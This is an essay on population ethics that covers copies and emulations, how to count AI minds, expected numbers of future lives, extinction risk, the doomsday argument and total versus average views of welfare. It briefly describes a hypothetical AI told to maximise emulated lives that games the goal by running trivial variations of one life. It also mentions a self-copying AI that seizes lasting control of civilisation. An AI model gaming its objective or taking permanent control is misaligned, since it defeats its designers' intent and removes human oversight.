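Many people would still prefer N different people to N copies of one. Kent called the view that N copies are worth less than N different lives "replication inferiority", and the stronger view that they are worth no more than one life "replication futility". The argument for futility is that once Alice has lived her life, repeating it adds nothing to the universe or for Alice. The weaker view appealed to him partly because a universe with a billion identical Alices seemed less good than one with a billion different people,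 and partly because it seemed unfair to give Alice N lives and everyone else none. He granted that the usual reason for diminishing returns is missing here. Someone who has eaten ten oranges enjoys the eleventh less, but nobody outside meets the eleventh Alice, and she doesn't remember the other ten.

If exact copies add little value, so do copies that differ only in the shade of one pixel seen for a moment. Kent imagined an artificial intelligence with instructions to produce as many emulated lives as possible. It would find the human life that is easiest to run and run it everywhere. If its programmers then ruled out identical lives, it would run trivial variations. To prevent this, they would need a measure of the distance between two lives, d(L, L′), and a rule such as:

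d(L, L′) < ε ⇒ |V(L) − V(L′)| < δ(ε)

V is the value of a life, and δ is a function that shrinks to zero as ε does, so lives that are close together have nearly the same value. This rule alone would still allow a million near-copies to be worth a million lives, so Kent also asked for a function that values a whole set of lives, V(L₁, …, Lₙ), within limits that depend on the distances between them.

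Kent did not propose a particular d, and choosing one safely seems hard. If the distances between living people are finite, some group of existing people could be worth less than a random group of the same size because its members resemble each other. Kent warned that such arguments could be thinly disguised attempts to dehumanise people. He suggested treating the distance between any two people now alive as infinite for practical purposes. The rule would then have to change somewhere between today's humans and near-identical emulations, and he had no principle for deciding where.

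A distance function could also cap the count. If the space of possible lives is compact, which roughly means that its variety is limited, a large enough population must contain two lives that are closer together than any chosen distance. The number of distinct lives would then stop rising, however many galaxies people settled. The reachable universe need not contain an exact repeat, because about 180 independent yes-or-no differences are enough to give each of 10⁵⁴ digital lives its own combination. But with only 180 differences, most of those lives would have a neighbour that differed in a single respect, and a stricter standard for distinctness would produce a much lower cap.

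### Identical experiences

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asked whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or one. He called these answers Duplication and Unification, and defended Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so suffering would be no reason to object to it. The universe may be infinite, in which case chance would produce every possible brain state somewhere. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any pain or pleasure, because every experience would exist anyway.

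Unification would also make it harder to learn from observation. Astronomers measure the Big Bang's leftover radiation at about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers measure 3.1 by mistake, but we can trust 2.7 because far more observers measure the true value. Bostrom argued that this majority would disappear if identical experiences counted only once.

These arguments support counting the million copies as a million streams. They do not show that the copies are worth a million lives, since Kent allowed that each Alice might have her own experiences and that repeating them might still be worthless. But the infinite universe is a serious problem for replication futility, because somebody in it lives Alice's life anyway. If repeats are worthless, then running her emulation even once is worthless, and so is every ordinary birth. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of futility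 would have to compare lives only within some limited region.

Even replication inferiority is harder to accept as a general rule when lives contain pain. Kent's thought experiment includes only good lives, and it is hard to believe that the millionth copy of a tortured mind matters less than the first. We could reasonably count exact copies for less than new people when measuring lives enabled, but applying the same discount to suffering could excuse terrible things.

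The number of streams may not be a whole number either. Bostrom imagined slicing every wire and component of a computer lengthwise. Merely imagining the division changes nothing, but inserting a sheet of insulation creates two computers, because each half could then respond to different inputs on its own. By his reasoning, it also creates two minds. If the insulation leaks at random, there is no sharp point at which the second mind appears, and a computer built from unreliable parts raises the same problem for a single mind. He accepted that a system might support 0.85 of a mind, with every experience feeling just as it would in a whole one. Kent also considered subdivided wires, but suggested that if it is unclear whether one computer contains several copies, perhaps separate copies can share a single set of experiences.

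### Copies that last a day

The emulation that becomes 1,000 copies each morning doesn't produce exact repeats, because the copies spend the day differently. If the owner merges them at night into one mind that remembers everything, a single person gains 1,000 days of experience in one calendar day, much as the fast emulation does.

Deletion is harder to classify. If each deleted copy was a life, the year contains about 365,000 lives, nearly all of them a day long. The owner could double that number by deleting the copies every twelve hours, without adding any experience. Alternatively, all the copies are one person, who loses 999 days of memories every night.

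Kent discusses a related case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a machine destroys a person and builds two replicas elsewhere. Parfit argued that the person is neither replica, but that this matters little because each replica continues the person's memories and plans, which makes duplication about as good as ordinary survival. He noted that two replicas would have twice as many years to live, but seems to have given this little weight, and Kent was surprised that he did not explain why. By Parfit's standard, counting 999 full deaths a night would exaggerate the loss, since the remaining copy continues everything except the others' last day. Subjective years are the safest unit here because the total is 1,000 whether the owner merges the copies or deletes them.

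### Humans only?

All four cases start from a human brain. The machine minds in the Replacement future do not, so a human-only count leaves them out.

A human-only count is practical because it doesn't require deciding which machines are conscious, and running more software can't raise it. It also treats human extinction as the loss of all future lives, which many people want from a measure of catastrophe. If machine minds counted, a future in which they had killed all humans could score higher than every future with humans in it, even if people were wrong to think the machines felt anything.

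The main objection is that flourishing machine minds would count for nothing. Who counts as human is also unclear. Kent expected that our descendants might include genetically engineered humans, people living in symbiosis with artificial intelligence, emulations and mixtures of these. An emulation has human memories but no human body. Someone who counts it because of how its mind works has no obvious reason to exclude a machine with an equally rich mind of a different origin.

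None of the totals include animals, and it is unclear how to count them. Mogensen reports that bees, dragonflies and flies can detect flickering at 200 to 350 flashes a second, whereas humans see a steady light above about 60. If subjective time scaled with flicker rate, a year of a bee's life would contain three to six human years, though in his view this would not in itself make the bee's pains worse. A distance function might lower the total for animals. Kent asked whether one worker ant's life differs significantly from another's, and asked the same about cows and sheep.

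Combining humans, bees and machines into a single total would require weights for how much each counts. Without defensible weights, it is better to report a separate total for each. An outcome in which machines replace humans would then score zero for humans and an unknown number for machines, which at least distinguishes it from an empty planet.

### Counting AI minds

A separate total for machines also needs a unit. Existing AI systems resemble the emulation spread over many machines. When someone talks to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude, one reply may come from a server in New York and the next from one in Texas, and each server handles many other conversations at the same time. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compared the candidates for what the mind in such a system would be, if there is one.

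Suppose one model runs on 10,000 servers and holds a million conversations, each 1,000 word fragments long. In 10,000 of them, the model shifts once from its usual role of helpful assistant to the same second character. The candidates give very different totals:

| What counts as one mind | Number of minds |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 1 |
| Each character, across all conversations | 2 |
| Each server running the model | 10,000 |
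| Each conversation | 1,000,000 |
| Each stretch of a conversation in one character | 1,010,000 |
| Each computation of one word fragment | 1,000,000,000 |

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that only single computations and physical machines could plausibly be conscious, because too little connects one computation to the next for a mind to last through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin replied that each computation draws on stored results from all the earlier ones, which hold far more than the visible text. For example, when researchers asked Claude to complete a rhyme, it represented the final word, "rabbit", before beginning the line, and this influenced the words leading up to it.

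They also ran a small experiment on a conversation that had led another model to present itself as conscious. They altered only the stored results from the model's own replies, then asked it who it was. Without the change, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. With the change, it called itself a "language model" every time. Beckmann and Butlin described the results as preliminary. They considered conversations and the two character-based units the strongest candidates, so the count in the example still ranges from 2 to 1,010,000. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) cautions that finding the internal cause of a character trait does not establish the boundaries of a mind.

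Some disagreements about counting arise because people count for different purposes. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a way to count AIs so that legal responsibility can be assigned for AIs' actions. It counts units with stable, coherent goals, because a penalty deters an agent only by obstructing its goals. A million copies working towards the same goal could then count as one agent, which would be a poor count for welfare if each copy could suffer separately.

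*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a Rethink Priorities report, forecasts the number of digital minds by counting the roles that AI systems fill. A cluster of computers that provides virtual friends for a hundred people counts as a hundred minds. A system qualifies if it has outward traits such as consistent goals, a stable personality and the ability to learn, whether or not it feels anything, so many of these minds might not be digital persons. Based on the likely demand for companions, assistants and workers, Shiller's median forecast is about 5 million minds in 2030 and 250 million in 2035. The upper end of his range for 2035 is 20 billion, more than twice the present human population.

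These figures count individuals, many of whom would be idle most of the time. Shiller expected a virtual friend to run for about six hours a week. If all 250 million minds were virtual friends running at human speed, together they would experience only about 9 million subjective years per calendar year.

Shiller also weighted minds by giving each of five traits a score from 1 to 3, squaring the total and dividing by 225, the highest possible result. A virtual friend scores 0.87. A system with the lowest score on every trait still gets 0.11, so nine of them would equal one system with the highest scores. He used the weights only for rough comparisons. If they were used to trade one kind of life against another, enough very simple programs would outweigh a human population.

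Shiller thought computing power was unlikely to be the main limit on these numbers before 2050. They depend more on how many digital companions and workers people want, and on whether companies give their AI workers anything like a personality.

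## From possible lives to expected lives

Shiller's median forecast is 250 million digital minds in 2035, far fewer than the 85 trillion that 1 per cent of the Earth's sunlight could power. Such gaps are normal because a carrying capacity is an upper limit. The number of people who will live somewhere also depends on whether humanity survives, whether anyone builds the habitats or computers, and whether anyone wants to fill them.

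To get from possible lives to expected lives, one lists the futures that might happen, multiplies the number of lives in each by its probability, and adds up the results:

E = p₁N₁ + p₂N₂ + p₃N₃ + …

The expected number of lives may not match the number in any possible future. If humanity had a 99 per cent chance of 10¹¹ further lives and a 1 per cent chance of 10¹⁷, the expected number would be about 10¹⁵.

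### A small chance of a very long future

The philosophers Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, gave humanity a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in about a billion years. With ten billion lives a century:

0.001 × 10⁷ centuries × 10¹⁰ lives a century = 10¹⁴ lives

They meant this calculation to be cautious. They thought it would be hubristic to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that humanity will not last that long. The calculation also leaves out space settlement and any lives in futures where humanity dies out earlier.

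The 0.1 per cent chance of survival is less modest than it looks, because it covers ten million centuries. If the risk of extinction were constant, it would have to be about seven in ten million per century to give humanity that chance. At a constant risk of 0.1 per cent per century, the chance of survival would be about one in 10⁴³⁴⁵. So anyone who accepts the 0.1 per cent chance of survival must think it at least possible that the risk will become extremely low and stay there.

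Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, used three estimates of the expected number of future lives: 10¹⁴ if humanity stays on Earth, a low estimate of 10¹⁸, and a main estimate of 10²⁴, which they thought any reasonable calculation would reach. The higher numbers come from small probabilities of very large futures. A one-in-a-billion chance of filling the solar system is enough for 10¹⁸ expected lives. A 0.01 per cent chance of filling the Milky Way would add 10³², based on Newberry's figure of 10³⁶ lives for the galaxy, which is too low.

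Bad futures can't lower the expected total as much as large futures can raise it. A 50 per cent chance of immediate extinction only halves the total, while a 1 per cent chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies the 10¹⁴ estimate by a hundred. The largest future on the list therefore determines the total, and the probabilities of all the smaller ones hardly matter.

The choice between the three estimates can change which use of money looks best. Greaves and MacAskill compared several ways of spending $100 with spending it on bednets against malaria, which saves about 0.025 lives. They assumed that $1 billion of AI safety work would lower the risk of existential catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points.

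| Expected future lives | Lives added per $100, detecting asteroids | Lives added per $100, AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 300,000 | 1 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.3 | 1 million |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.00003 | 100 |

Asteroid detection comes out about ten million times better than bednets on the main estimate and about 800 times worse on the lowest. AI safety beats bednets on every estimate, but its inputs rest on much weaker evidence. The asteroid figures start from a survey that NASA carried out, whereas Greaves and MacAskill had no hard data on what AI safety spending achieves and relied on expert surveys and their own judgement.

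### Extinction risk in every century

A simple model shows how much the risk matters. Suppose n people live in each century and humanity has the same chance r of dying out in each. It survives i centuries with probability (1 − r)ⁱ. Counting a century's lives only if humanity gets through that century, the expected number of lives is:

E = n(1 − r) + n(1 − r)² + n(1 − r)³ + … = n(1 − r)/r

For small risks this is nearly n/r, so halving the risk doubles the expected number of lives, just as doubling the population does. The model discounts later lives much as economists discount future benefits, but only because those lives are less likely to happen. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) endorses using a constant probability of extinction as a discount rate.

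Making it through the present century is worth n/r lives in this model, so lowering this century's risk by one percentage point adds 0.01 × n/r. With ten billion lives a century:

| Risk per century | Expected future lives | Lives added by one percentage point less risk this century |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 10% | 9 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁹ |
| 1% | 10¹² | 10¹⁰ |
| 0.1% | 10¹³ | 10¹¹ |
| 0.01% | 10¹⁴ | 10¹² |

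The same percentage point is worth a thousand times more if each later century carries a risk of 0.01 per cent than if each carries 10 per cent. A more dangerous future makes safety in this century less valuable, because the people it saves will probably have few descendants.

High risk also removes most of the advantage of a large territory. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the expected number of lives in even a full solar system is only four centuries' worth, about 4 × 10¹⁹ instead of the 10²⁷ in Newberry's table. Settlement might lower the risk, since a disaster on one planet need not reach the others, but anyone who relies on that has to argue for a lower r as well as a higher n.

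### Thorstad's objections and the time of perils

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad used models of this kind to argue against the large estimates. The journal *Ethics* published the paper in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

Bostrom claimed in 2013 that if Earth supported a billion people at a time for another billion years, there would be 10¹⁶ lives, so reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 10⁸ lives. Thorstad replied that this treats the risk over ten million centuries as if it were one event. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving them all, the risk would have to average less than about two in a million per century. Toby Ord puts the risk for this century at one in six, so this apparently tiny reduction could require cutting the risk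 to about a hundred-thousandth of its present level and persuading every later generation to keep it there.

Thorstad also objected that estimates of the benefit of reducing one danger tend to leave out all the others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had considered spending $250 billion to achieve a relative reduction of 1 per cent in the risk of biological extinction. They assumed that 10¹⁶ life-years were at stake, and one of their three models of the risk gave a cost of $18 to $50 per life-year. Thorstad kept the spending and the biological risk the same, but assumed that humanity faces a total risk of 20 per cent a century and that the spending reduces risk only in this century. The cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000 per life-year. At a total risk of 1 per cent a century, it was $1,800 to $5,000, still far above his estimate of roughly $100 for the best global health charities.

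More surprisingly, Thorstad showed in *High risk, low reward* that pessimism about a constant risk r does not make it more valuable to reduce this century's risk by a given fraction f. The reduction adds f × n lives whatever the value of r. Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 10 per cent adds five billion lives, and so does cutting it from 2 to 1 per cent. Even eliminating it would add only one more century's worth of people.

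The usual reply is that the risk won't be constant. Carl Sagan thought that a civilisation passes through a "time of perils" after it gains dangerous technologies and before it learns to control them, and Ord and others have taken up the idea. Thorstad worked out how such a period would change the calculation. The table below restates some of his results in lives, again assuming ten billion lives a century. The risk during the dangerous period is 20 per cent a century, reduced to 18 per cent in the first century only.

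| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 billion | 4 billion | 1 billion |
| 0.1% | 160 billion | 28 billion | 1 billion |
| 0.01% | 1.6 trillion | 270 billion | 1 billion |

The benefit is large only if the danger is brief and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compared this with a person's own prospects. Someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend, but can expect a long life afterwards, has good reason to spend heavily on surviving until Monday. If they faced the same odds every day for a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

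He doubted the arguments for expecting a short time of perils. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, but neither said much about how that would lower the risk by a factor of thousands. Ord thought that greater unity would help, because each nation now looks after its own citizens and neglects everyone else. But India and China each have more than 15 per cent of the world's people, so uniting everyone would make safety at most about seven times as important to either government.

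Leopold Aschenbrenner argued on economic grounds that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should shift resources towards safety until the risk falls towards zero. In his model, consumption creates the danger, but Thorstad pointed out that most people who worry about extinction blame new technology, and that technology meant for safety can be dangerous too. For example, a device for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards the Earth.

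He set aside the argument most relevant to a singularity, that advanced AI might end the period of danger by putting civilisation under a single controller able to manage every other risk. Greaves and MacAskill describe a related possibility, that a ruling AI might keep control for as long as civilisation lasts, because it could copy itself and would not age. They present this mainly as a danger, since the AI's goals might be terrible, but many of the futures in which it happens would contain enormous populations.

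I would not read Thorstad's criticisms as showing that the expected number of lives is small. They give reasons to doubt that the risk will fall for good, and the expected number can stay high in spite of a lot of doubt. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the risk remains at 10 per cent a century and a 1 per cent chance that, after this century, it drops to one in a million. Surviving this century is then worth:

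0.99 × 10¹¹ + 0.01 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 10¹⁴ lives

Nearly all of the expected number of lives comes from the unlikely case. That case would be unimportant only if its probability were well below one in 100,000, and doubts about Sagan's optimism don't justify that much confidence. But this reply makes the whole calculation depend on a possibility that its user thinks will probably not come true.

### Who will be born?

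The n in these models is also a guess. Thorstad's remaining objection was that the large estimates assume a population near carrying capacity, whereas demographers expect the population to shrink. In most rich countries, people have long had too few children to replace themselves.

He reports a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears of how many people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. They estimated between 20 and 30 billion, without allowing for extinction. At 1.8 children per woman, the total was still only about 30 billion.

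A rough calculation shows why the number is so low. It takes about 2.1 children per woman to keep a population steady, so at 1.66 each generation is about 79 per cent as large as the one before. If B people are born in the first generation and q is this ratio, then:

total future births = B + Bq + Bq² + … = B / (1 − q)

About four billion people are now born every 30 years. The formula gives about 19 billion future births at 1.66 children per woman and 28 billion at 1.8. A population of ten billion would fall below one million in about 1,200 years. After that, the count would be almost the same whether humanity lasted another thousand years or another billion.

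If fertility stays that low, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point adds at most 200 to 300 million lives, compared with a trillion in the safest row of the constant-population model. Raising the birth rate could then add far more lives than preventing extinction. Smaller disasters also matter more. A population limited by food grows back after a war, but one that is shrinking by choice may not, in which case the victims' potential descendants are lost too. Thorstad cites Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, who argue that a war or famine in the coming decades could prevent a tenth or a hundredth as many future lives as extinction would.

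Nobody can know that fertility will stay below replacement for a thousand years. One reason to expect a recovery is that groups with large families will make up a growing share of the population. If women in such a group have three children on average, the group keeps growing as long as more than 70 per cent of those children adopt its habits, since 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, roughly the replacement rate. If the group started with 1 per cent of the population and kept all its children, it would outnumber everyone else in about 230 years.

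Thorstad answered that fertility is also falling quickly in the most fertile groups, that children only partly inherit their parents' wish for a large family, and that a takeover would need several centuries, during which habits can change. These seem good reasons not to predict a recovery by 2300, but they are much weaker over a million years, because only one group has to stay above replacement. A population that grew by 1 per cent per generation would go from ten billion to the solar system's 2 × 10¹⁹ in about 65,000 years. But no known group has kept a preference for large families for anywhere near that long.

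Thorstad noted that birth rates fell even as washing machines, disposable nappies, fertility treatment and shorter working hours made raising children easier. Some people expect future technology to make it even easier.

Digital people could change the expected number of lives more, because copying a mind takes no pregnancy or upbringing. Thorstad granted that digital populations designed to value expansion might be much more likely than humans to fill the space available. Whether they would do so depends on who controls the copying. Shiller's forecast assumes that companies and customers decide, and they may want only a limited number of assistants. If the minds decided, those that chose to copy themselves most would soon be the majority, and resources would again limit the population.

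Even then, growth takes time. Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* compares spending money on reducing extinction risk with spending it on an immediate benefit such as global health. According to Thorstad, in one of Tarsney's models humanity starts spreading through space a thousand years from now, at a tenth of the speed of light. Reducing extinction risk then has the higher expected value if the long-run risk is below about 1.3 per cent a century. Thorstad supposed instead that settlers need a thousand years to fill each new planet before they move on to a star five light years away. This lowers the speed of expansion to a two-hundredth of the speed of light, and the long-run risk would have to be below about 0.15 per cent a century.

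The number of stars reached by a given date grows with the cube of the expansion speed, because the settled region is a sphere. Expanding twenty times more slowly therefore means reaching 8,000 times fewer stars. The permitted risk falls only by a factor of about nine, because a somewhat safer civilisation has much longer to expand.

### Speed against safety

Expected lives can also guide the choice between reaching a vast future sooner and making it more likely. Bostrom argued in 2003 that every second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster loses about 3 × 10¹³ potential lives, even on his cautious estimate, which counts only biological people. That seems to make faster technological progress the most urgent task.

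Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. The supercluster would produce 10²¹ lives a year, or 10³⁰ over a billion years. A delay of ten million years loses 10²⁸ of them. An extra percentage point of probability that the settlement happens at all gains 0.01 × 10³⁰, which is also 10²⁸. If the settled future would last T years, a delay of D years and a percentage point of risk are equally costly when:

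D / T = 0.01

Digital people would multiply the losses from delay and from extinction by the same amount, so the argument does not depend on any of the doubtful estimates of how many people each star could support. Since galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom concluded that a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction outweighs a delay of more than ten million years, and that anyone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible should put safety well ahead of speed.

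The equation assumes that the future ends at a fixed date, such as the death of the stars, so each year of delay removes one year from it. It also assumes that raising the chance of getting through the transition by one percentage point is worth one percent of the entire billion years. That is true only if humanity is almost perfectly safe afterwards, as Thorstad's objection to Bostrom's later claim shows.

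More importantly, the delay has to be safe. For a wait of ten million years to add less than one percentage point of risk, the risk would have to stay below one in ten million per century. Even a short wait can do more harm through added risk than through lost time. Ten years is 10⁻⁸ of a billion years, so on Bostrom's reasoning a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point. But if humanity faces a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction per century from other causes while it waits, ten years adds about 0.01 percentage points of risk, 10,000 times that reduction. *Forecast for the Next Eon* similarly multiplies the number of future observers by a function for existential risk, and treats that risk as a further disadvantage of settling space later.

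Bostrom's comparison therefore supports waiting only if the transition itself is the main danger and the extra time makes it safer. If other dangers are greater, and the new technology would protect people from them, hurrying is safer. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) lists faster technological breakthroughs and faster space settlement as possible priorities for the same reason, provided they can happen before a catastrophe. All this assumes that possible people count as much as living ones. People now alive have a stronger interest in speed, because they might die during a delay.

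### When tiny probabilities decide everything

In most of the calculations above, nearly all of the expected lives come from an unlikely future. Greaves and MacAskill considered this one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail, and illustrated it with a choice between two options. The first saves a thousand people for certain. The second has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸), which is a million expected lives. The second saves more people in expectation, but anyone who chooses it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die.

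The problem also arises with ordinary actions. If the reachable universe could hold 2 × 10⁵⁴ digital lives, a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of affecting whether they exist amounts to 2 × 10¹⁴ expected lives, more than Continuation contains. Almost any action might have a chance of that size of causing or preventing those lives. Counting lives was attractive partly because the ranking could stay the same despite large errors in the estimates. Once the counts are multiplied by probabilities, an error in the fortieth decimal place of a probability can reverse the ranking.

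Greaves and MacAskill reply that the unforeseeable effects of everyday choices cancel out, because a trip to the shops is as likely to help the far future as to harm it. That argument works only when there is no reason, however slight, to expect one more than the other.

Ignoring probabilities below some threshold has odd results too. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, whose argument Greaves and MacAskill summarise, imagine a long series of gambles. The first saves a thousand people for certain, and each later gamble multiplies the number saved by a thousand and the chance of success by 0.999. Each seems better than the one before, but after about 28,000 steps the chance of success is one in a trillion. Anyone who prefers the first gamble to the last must either have circular preferences or reject some step. Rejecting a step means holding that, at some point, no increase in the number saved,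 however large, could make up for a very slightly smaller chance of success.

Greaves and MacAskill suggest that governments may not face the problem in practice. People wear helmets and seat belts against risks of one in a million, and a billion dollars spent on AI safety would, by their estimate, have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. A single donor giving $10,000 would have a chance of about one in ten billion, and they admit that few ordinary decisions depend on chances that small. Their answer also covers only the chance of averting a catastrophe. A one-in-100,000 chance isn't tiny, but the figure of 10²⁴ lives depends on a further small chance that the survivors go on to fill the galaxy. Tarsney similarly found that the case for focusing on the far future looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world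 it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

### The doomsday argument

There is also an argument that vast futures are much less likely than they seem. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed it from the 1980s onwards. It uses only the number of people born so far, about 100 billion.

Suppose humanity seems equally likely to have a short future, with 200 billion people ever born, or a long one, with 100 trillion. Someone born at a random place among 200 billion people has a one-in-200-billion chance of being number 100 billion. Among 100 trillion people, the chance is one in 100 trillion, which is 500 times lower. By Bayes' rule, finding oneself at about that place therefore lowers the probability of the long future from 50 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

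In general, the argument divides the probability of each future by the total number of lives in it, N, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Calculating expected lives means multiplying by N again, which cancels the division. A future with 10⁵⁴ lives therefore adds no more to the total than a future with 10¹² lives that was equally probable before the adjustment. In the example, the expected total drops from about 50 trillion to about 400 billion. If the argument is sound, it removes most of the expected lives and most of the tiny-probability problem, because the largest future no longer dominates the estimate.

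The main reply to the doomsday argument is that people should also treat their own existence as evidence. If one future has 500 times as many people as the other, any given person has 500 times as many chances to exist in it. Philosophers call this the self-indication assumption. It multiplies the probability of each future by N, the number of people who ever live in that future. The doomsday argument divides by N, so the two adjustments cancel and leave the original probabilities unchanged.

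Bostrom illustrated a strange consequence of the assumption with an example. In it, physicists have two theories of the universe that fit all the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They plan a simple experiment to find out which is true. A philosopher who accepts the assumption tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Many people find that as hard to believe as the doomsday argument.

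Some critics instead question who belongs in the sequence of births. The argument treats each of us as a random member of some group, and its conclusion depends on the group chosen. If the group contains only biological humans, it might end early because humans go extinct or because everyone born afterwards is a digital person.

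## Whether more lives make a future better

A reliable forecast of how many people will live is not enough to determine which future is best, because that depends on what those lives contribute to the value of the whole. Philosophers who study this question, in the field called population ethics, have given several incompatible answers. Some hold that adding happy people improves the world, and others that it makes no difference or even does harm.

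### When the count matches total welfare

The total view is the closest to a simple count. Total welfare W is the number of lives N multiplied by the average lifetime welfare w:

W = N × w

If the average is positive and the same in every future, the future with the most lives also has the most welfare. If the average is negative and the same everywhere, the largest future is the worst. Differences between positive averages don't matter when the difference in numbers is large enough. Future 1 has more total welfare than future 2 if:

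N₁ / N₂ > w₂ / w₁

A future with a million times as many lives is therefore better on the total view unless its average life is worth a millionth as much or less. This test may be hard to pass, even though few people think one good life is worth a million others, because the number of lives needed grows without limit as the average value of a life in the larger future approaches zero. Nobody knows whether the average value of 10⁵⁴ digital lives would be positive or negative.

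I chose the numbers for the invented futures so that they would fail this test. Multiplying welfare per life-year by lifespan gives an average lifetime welfare of 100 in Continuation, 5,000 in Longevity and 0.1 in Settlement. The table ranks the futures by four rules, the last of which subtracts a "critical level" of 1 from the welfare of each life before adding up the results. The table omits Replacement because it has no human lives and its machines' welfare is unspecified.

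| Rule | Continuation | Longevity | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | 10¹⁴ | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |
| Total welfare | 10¹⁴ × 100 = 10¹⁶ | 10¹³ × 5,000 = 5 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁷ × 0.1 = 10¹⁶ |
| Average lifetime welfare | 100 | 5,000 | 0.1 |
| Total above a critical level of 1 | 10¹⁴ × 99 = 9.9 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹³ × 4,999 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁷ × (−0.9) = −9 × 10¹⁶ |

Settlement ranks first and Longevity last when we count lives. Longevity ranks first under every other rule. An empty future scores zero, and under the critical-level rule Settlement scores less than that, even though every life in it is worth living.

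### The total view and the Repugnant Conclusion

The total view is simple, and it counts a given amount of welfare equally whoever has it and whenever they live. Another argument for valuing larger populations starts from comparisons most people accept. Karnofsky presents it as a dialogue between his utilitarian and non-utilitarian sides in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good as “deaths prevented”*.

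He imagines three futures, with quality of life on a scale of 0 to 10. World A has 5 billion people at 8. World B has 5 billion at 8.1 and another 5 billion at 7. World C has 10 billion at 8. B seems better than A, because the first 5 billion are better off and the others have good lives too. C seems better than B, because half the people lose 0.1 points and the other half gain a full point. It follows that C is better than A, although they differ only in that C has twice as many people. Anyone who thinks that extra happy people add nothing has to reject one of these steps.

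A similar argument leads to a much less comfortable result if the people added at each step are worse off than those in Karnofsky's example. Evening out the welfare then leaves everyone slightly below the original level, and after enough steps the best world is an enormous one in which every life is barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Its general form is that for any population with high welfare, there is a better one in which everyone's welfare is positive but as low as you like. The total view implies this directly. Settlement and Continuation have equal total welfare, so on this view Settlement would be the better future if it lasted one extra year. It would also be better than Longevity if it lasted more than five million years.

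Karnofsky's non-utilitarian side raises a harsher version. One world has 10¹⁸ flourishing people. Another has 10¹⁸ people in terrible suffering and a larger number, N, whose lives are just about worth living. If a flourishing life scores 100, a life of terrible suffering −100 and a life just about worth living 1, the second world is better on the total view once N exceeds 2 × 10²⁰. His utilitarian side accepts this, partly because nobody can picture such large numbers well enough to trust their intuitions about them. That is a reason to distrust the intuition about N, but 10¹⁸ people in agony are equally hard to picture, so we may also be underestimating how bad their suffering is.

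In 2021, more than two dozen philosophers and economists argued in a joint paper, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, and that avoiding it should no longer be the central aim of population ethics. The conclusion is then one drawback to weigh against the drawbacks of alternative theories, which are also serious.

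### Averages and critical levels

On the average view, only average welfare, w, matters. This fits the idea that we should want people to live well, however many there are. It also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, since adding more people cannot make up for a lower average.

For the same reason, the average view can make a huge number of good lives seem almost unimportant. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give the example of ten billion people who all have welfare 1. Raising everyone to 2 would bring the average to 2, while creating new people with welfare 1.5 could never bring it above 1.5, even if there were 10⁵⁰ of them.

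Worse, on the average view, creating a miserable person can be better than creating happy ones. Suppose 100 people have welfare 100. Adding one person at −100 lowers the average to about 98, but adding 100 people at 90 lowers it to 95. If everyone were at −100, adding people at −50 would count as an improvement.

Critical-level views keep the addition but require each life to reach a level c before it counts as a gain:

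V = N × (w − c)

If c is positive, lives that are barely worth living make the world worse, so the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't follow. Unlike the average view, this approach also lets us judge whether adding a life makes the world better without knowing how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

The drawback is that a future of lives worth living can score worse than a future of terrible ones. With c at 1, a future the size of Continuation in which everyone has a lifetime welfare of −100 scores about −10¹⁶. Settlement scores −9 × 10¹⁶, so it would be about nine times worse, even though nobody in it has a bad life.

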